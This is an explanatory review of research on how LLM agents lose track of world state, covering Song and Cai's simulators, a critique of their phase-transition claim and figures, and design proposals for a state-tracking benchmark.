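Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, used step-by-step fidelity to study how agents fail. They built three simulators that record the gold state after every action:

- In GraphNav, the agent finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches.
- In ToolDAG, it calls tools that need the outputs of earlier calls.
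- In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order.

The researchers varied state size, which is the number of things the agent has to track (5, 10, 20 or 40), and state dependency, which is the number of conditions that link each action to the current state (1, 2, 4 or 6). In the main grid, they ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with at most 40 steps per run.

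The agent kept a written record of the state. At each step, one call to the language model used this record to choose an action, and another updated the record with the result. The researchers could therefore compare the record directly with the gold state.

Success fell sharply as the state grew. In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at size 5, had mixed results at size 10 and failed in every run at sizes 20 and 40. In GraphNav, success depended on size and dependency together. In ToolDAG, success began to fall even at size 5 as dependency increased. GPT-4o mini handled somewhat larger problems than Haiku but showed the same general pattern.

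To see what went wrong first in the failed runs near the drop, the researchers compared when the record's average fidelity over a few steps fell below one half with when the agent first took an action that the rules didn't allow. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the state error came first, both came at the same step, or the invalid action came first.

| Simulator | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
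|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | 78 / 22 / 0 | 75 / 24 / 1 |
| GraphNav | 72 / 25 / 3 | 71 / 26 / 3 |
| ToolDAG | 76 / 22 / 2 | 73 / 25 / 2 |

In every case, the state error came a median of two steps before the first invalid action. With Haiku in StatefulPuzzle, average fidelity fell from 84 percent three steps before that action to 39 percent when it happened.

This supports the view that these agents lost track of the situation before they chose impossible actions, but the figures are only loosely consistent. A median lead of two steps means that at least half of the runs had already fallen below 50 percent fidelity two steps before the invalid action, yet average fidelity at that point was 63 to 73 percent. An average of 73 percent is possible only if the other runs were still almost perfect, some agents had partly recovered, or the averages and the median cover different runs.

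The comparison also leaves out runs in which the agent lost track but never made an invalid move. Song and Cai found in their follow-up study that valid moves by an agent that has lost track can be common. They subtracted fidelity from the share of valid actions in a set of research questions. The difference reached 0.86 when agents drew intermediate conclusions, so fidelity there was at most 0.14 even though most actions were valid. An engineer who waits for an error message may therefore notice the problem very late.

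### Is it a phase transition?

Song and Cai compare the drop in success to water boiling, where a small change near a critical point has a large effect, though they don't claim a phase transition in the strict physical sense. They contrast the drop with a gradual build-up of errors, and require success to fall by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings.

That requirement rules out the simplest way errors could accumulate. If doubling the state size doubles the number of independent chances to make a fatal mistake, a success rate of p becomes p², a drop of at most 25 points, from 50 to 25 percent. But a larger puzzle may also take more steps. If doubling the size quadruples the number of chances, p becomes p⁴, and success can fall from 63 to 16 percent even without a critical point.

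Haiku's drop in StatefulPuzzle seems steeper than that, but each size in the grid is double the one before, so even a smooth decline can look abrupt. A finer scan put Haiku's critical size at about 14. If success follows a smooth S-shaped curve that passes 50 percent at 14, it could be 88 percent at size 10 and 5 percent at size 20, and adding a fourteenth object would still lower it by only 12 points.

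The choice of simulator also made a sharp result more likely. StatefulPuzzle became the main test after a pilot that required both models to show a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of dependency, which is a difference of two runs at ten runs per level.

The models are weak by the standards of late 2026. The critical size was 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini's critical size was higher than that of the larger GPT-4o, which conflicts with Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models reach the boundary later. Four models are too few to show how the boundary moves as models improve.

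The follow-up gives some reason to doubt that ordinary failures look like a collapse. Stress that the researchers deliberately added predicted failure almost perfectly, but stress that arose naturally in customer-service tasks predicted it only modestly. In the ALFWorld household chores, agents weren't strongly trapped by wrong beliefs and could recover. Errors did cluster, though, so multiplying error rates as if errors were independent is only a rough guide to performance on long tasks.

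### A benchmark for state tracking

A benchmark built on these methods would need five features:

1. It records the gold state at every step. It also records which facts each observation revealed, as Liu and colleagues did, so that the scores don't confuse a fact the agent never saw with one it forgot.
2. It makes silent changes at unpredictable times and pairs each changed run with an unchanged control, like the paired worlds in StaleWorld. Some changes should be irrelevant to the task. An agent that distrusts everything would then lose points in the controls.
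3. It puts a price on every observation and repeats each task at several prices. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a related approach by measuring reward against the number of steps used. At a high price, a sensible agent will leave some changes undiscovered, so researchers should compare it with the best possible strategy at that price and not with perfect knowledge.
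4. It asks for probabilities on a discarded copy of the run, at the same points in changed and unchanged runs.
5. It scores noticing, revising and acting separately.

Chen and colleagues show why a single score isn't enough. In one of their scenes, a courier has to bring a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate. A language model running this world can end with the gate open even though the handover never happened. They therefore score events separately from the relations between them, such as which event had to cause which. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.75 for completing the required events but only 0.57 for the relations, and all eight models were weakest at causal relations.

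For silent changes, an agent notices when it stops believing the old value, revises when it records the right new one, and acts when its next relevant decision fits the new value. Suppose two agents each face 100 silent changes:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the change | 40 | 90 |
| Noticed and recorded the right new value | 36 | 80 |
| Noticed, recorded and acted correctly | 32 | 32 |

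A benchmark that counted only correct actions might rank these agents as equal. Agent A uses nearly everything it finds out but misses most changes, so it needs to look more often or in better places. Agent B finds most changes and records them correctly but ignores its record in 48 of 80 cases, so looking more would cost money and help very little.

The right action must also differ between each changed run and its control. If the robot would take the stairs whether or not the lift worked, its choice would not show whether it had noticed the breakdown.
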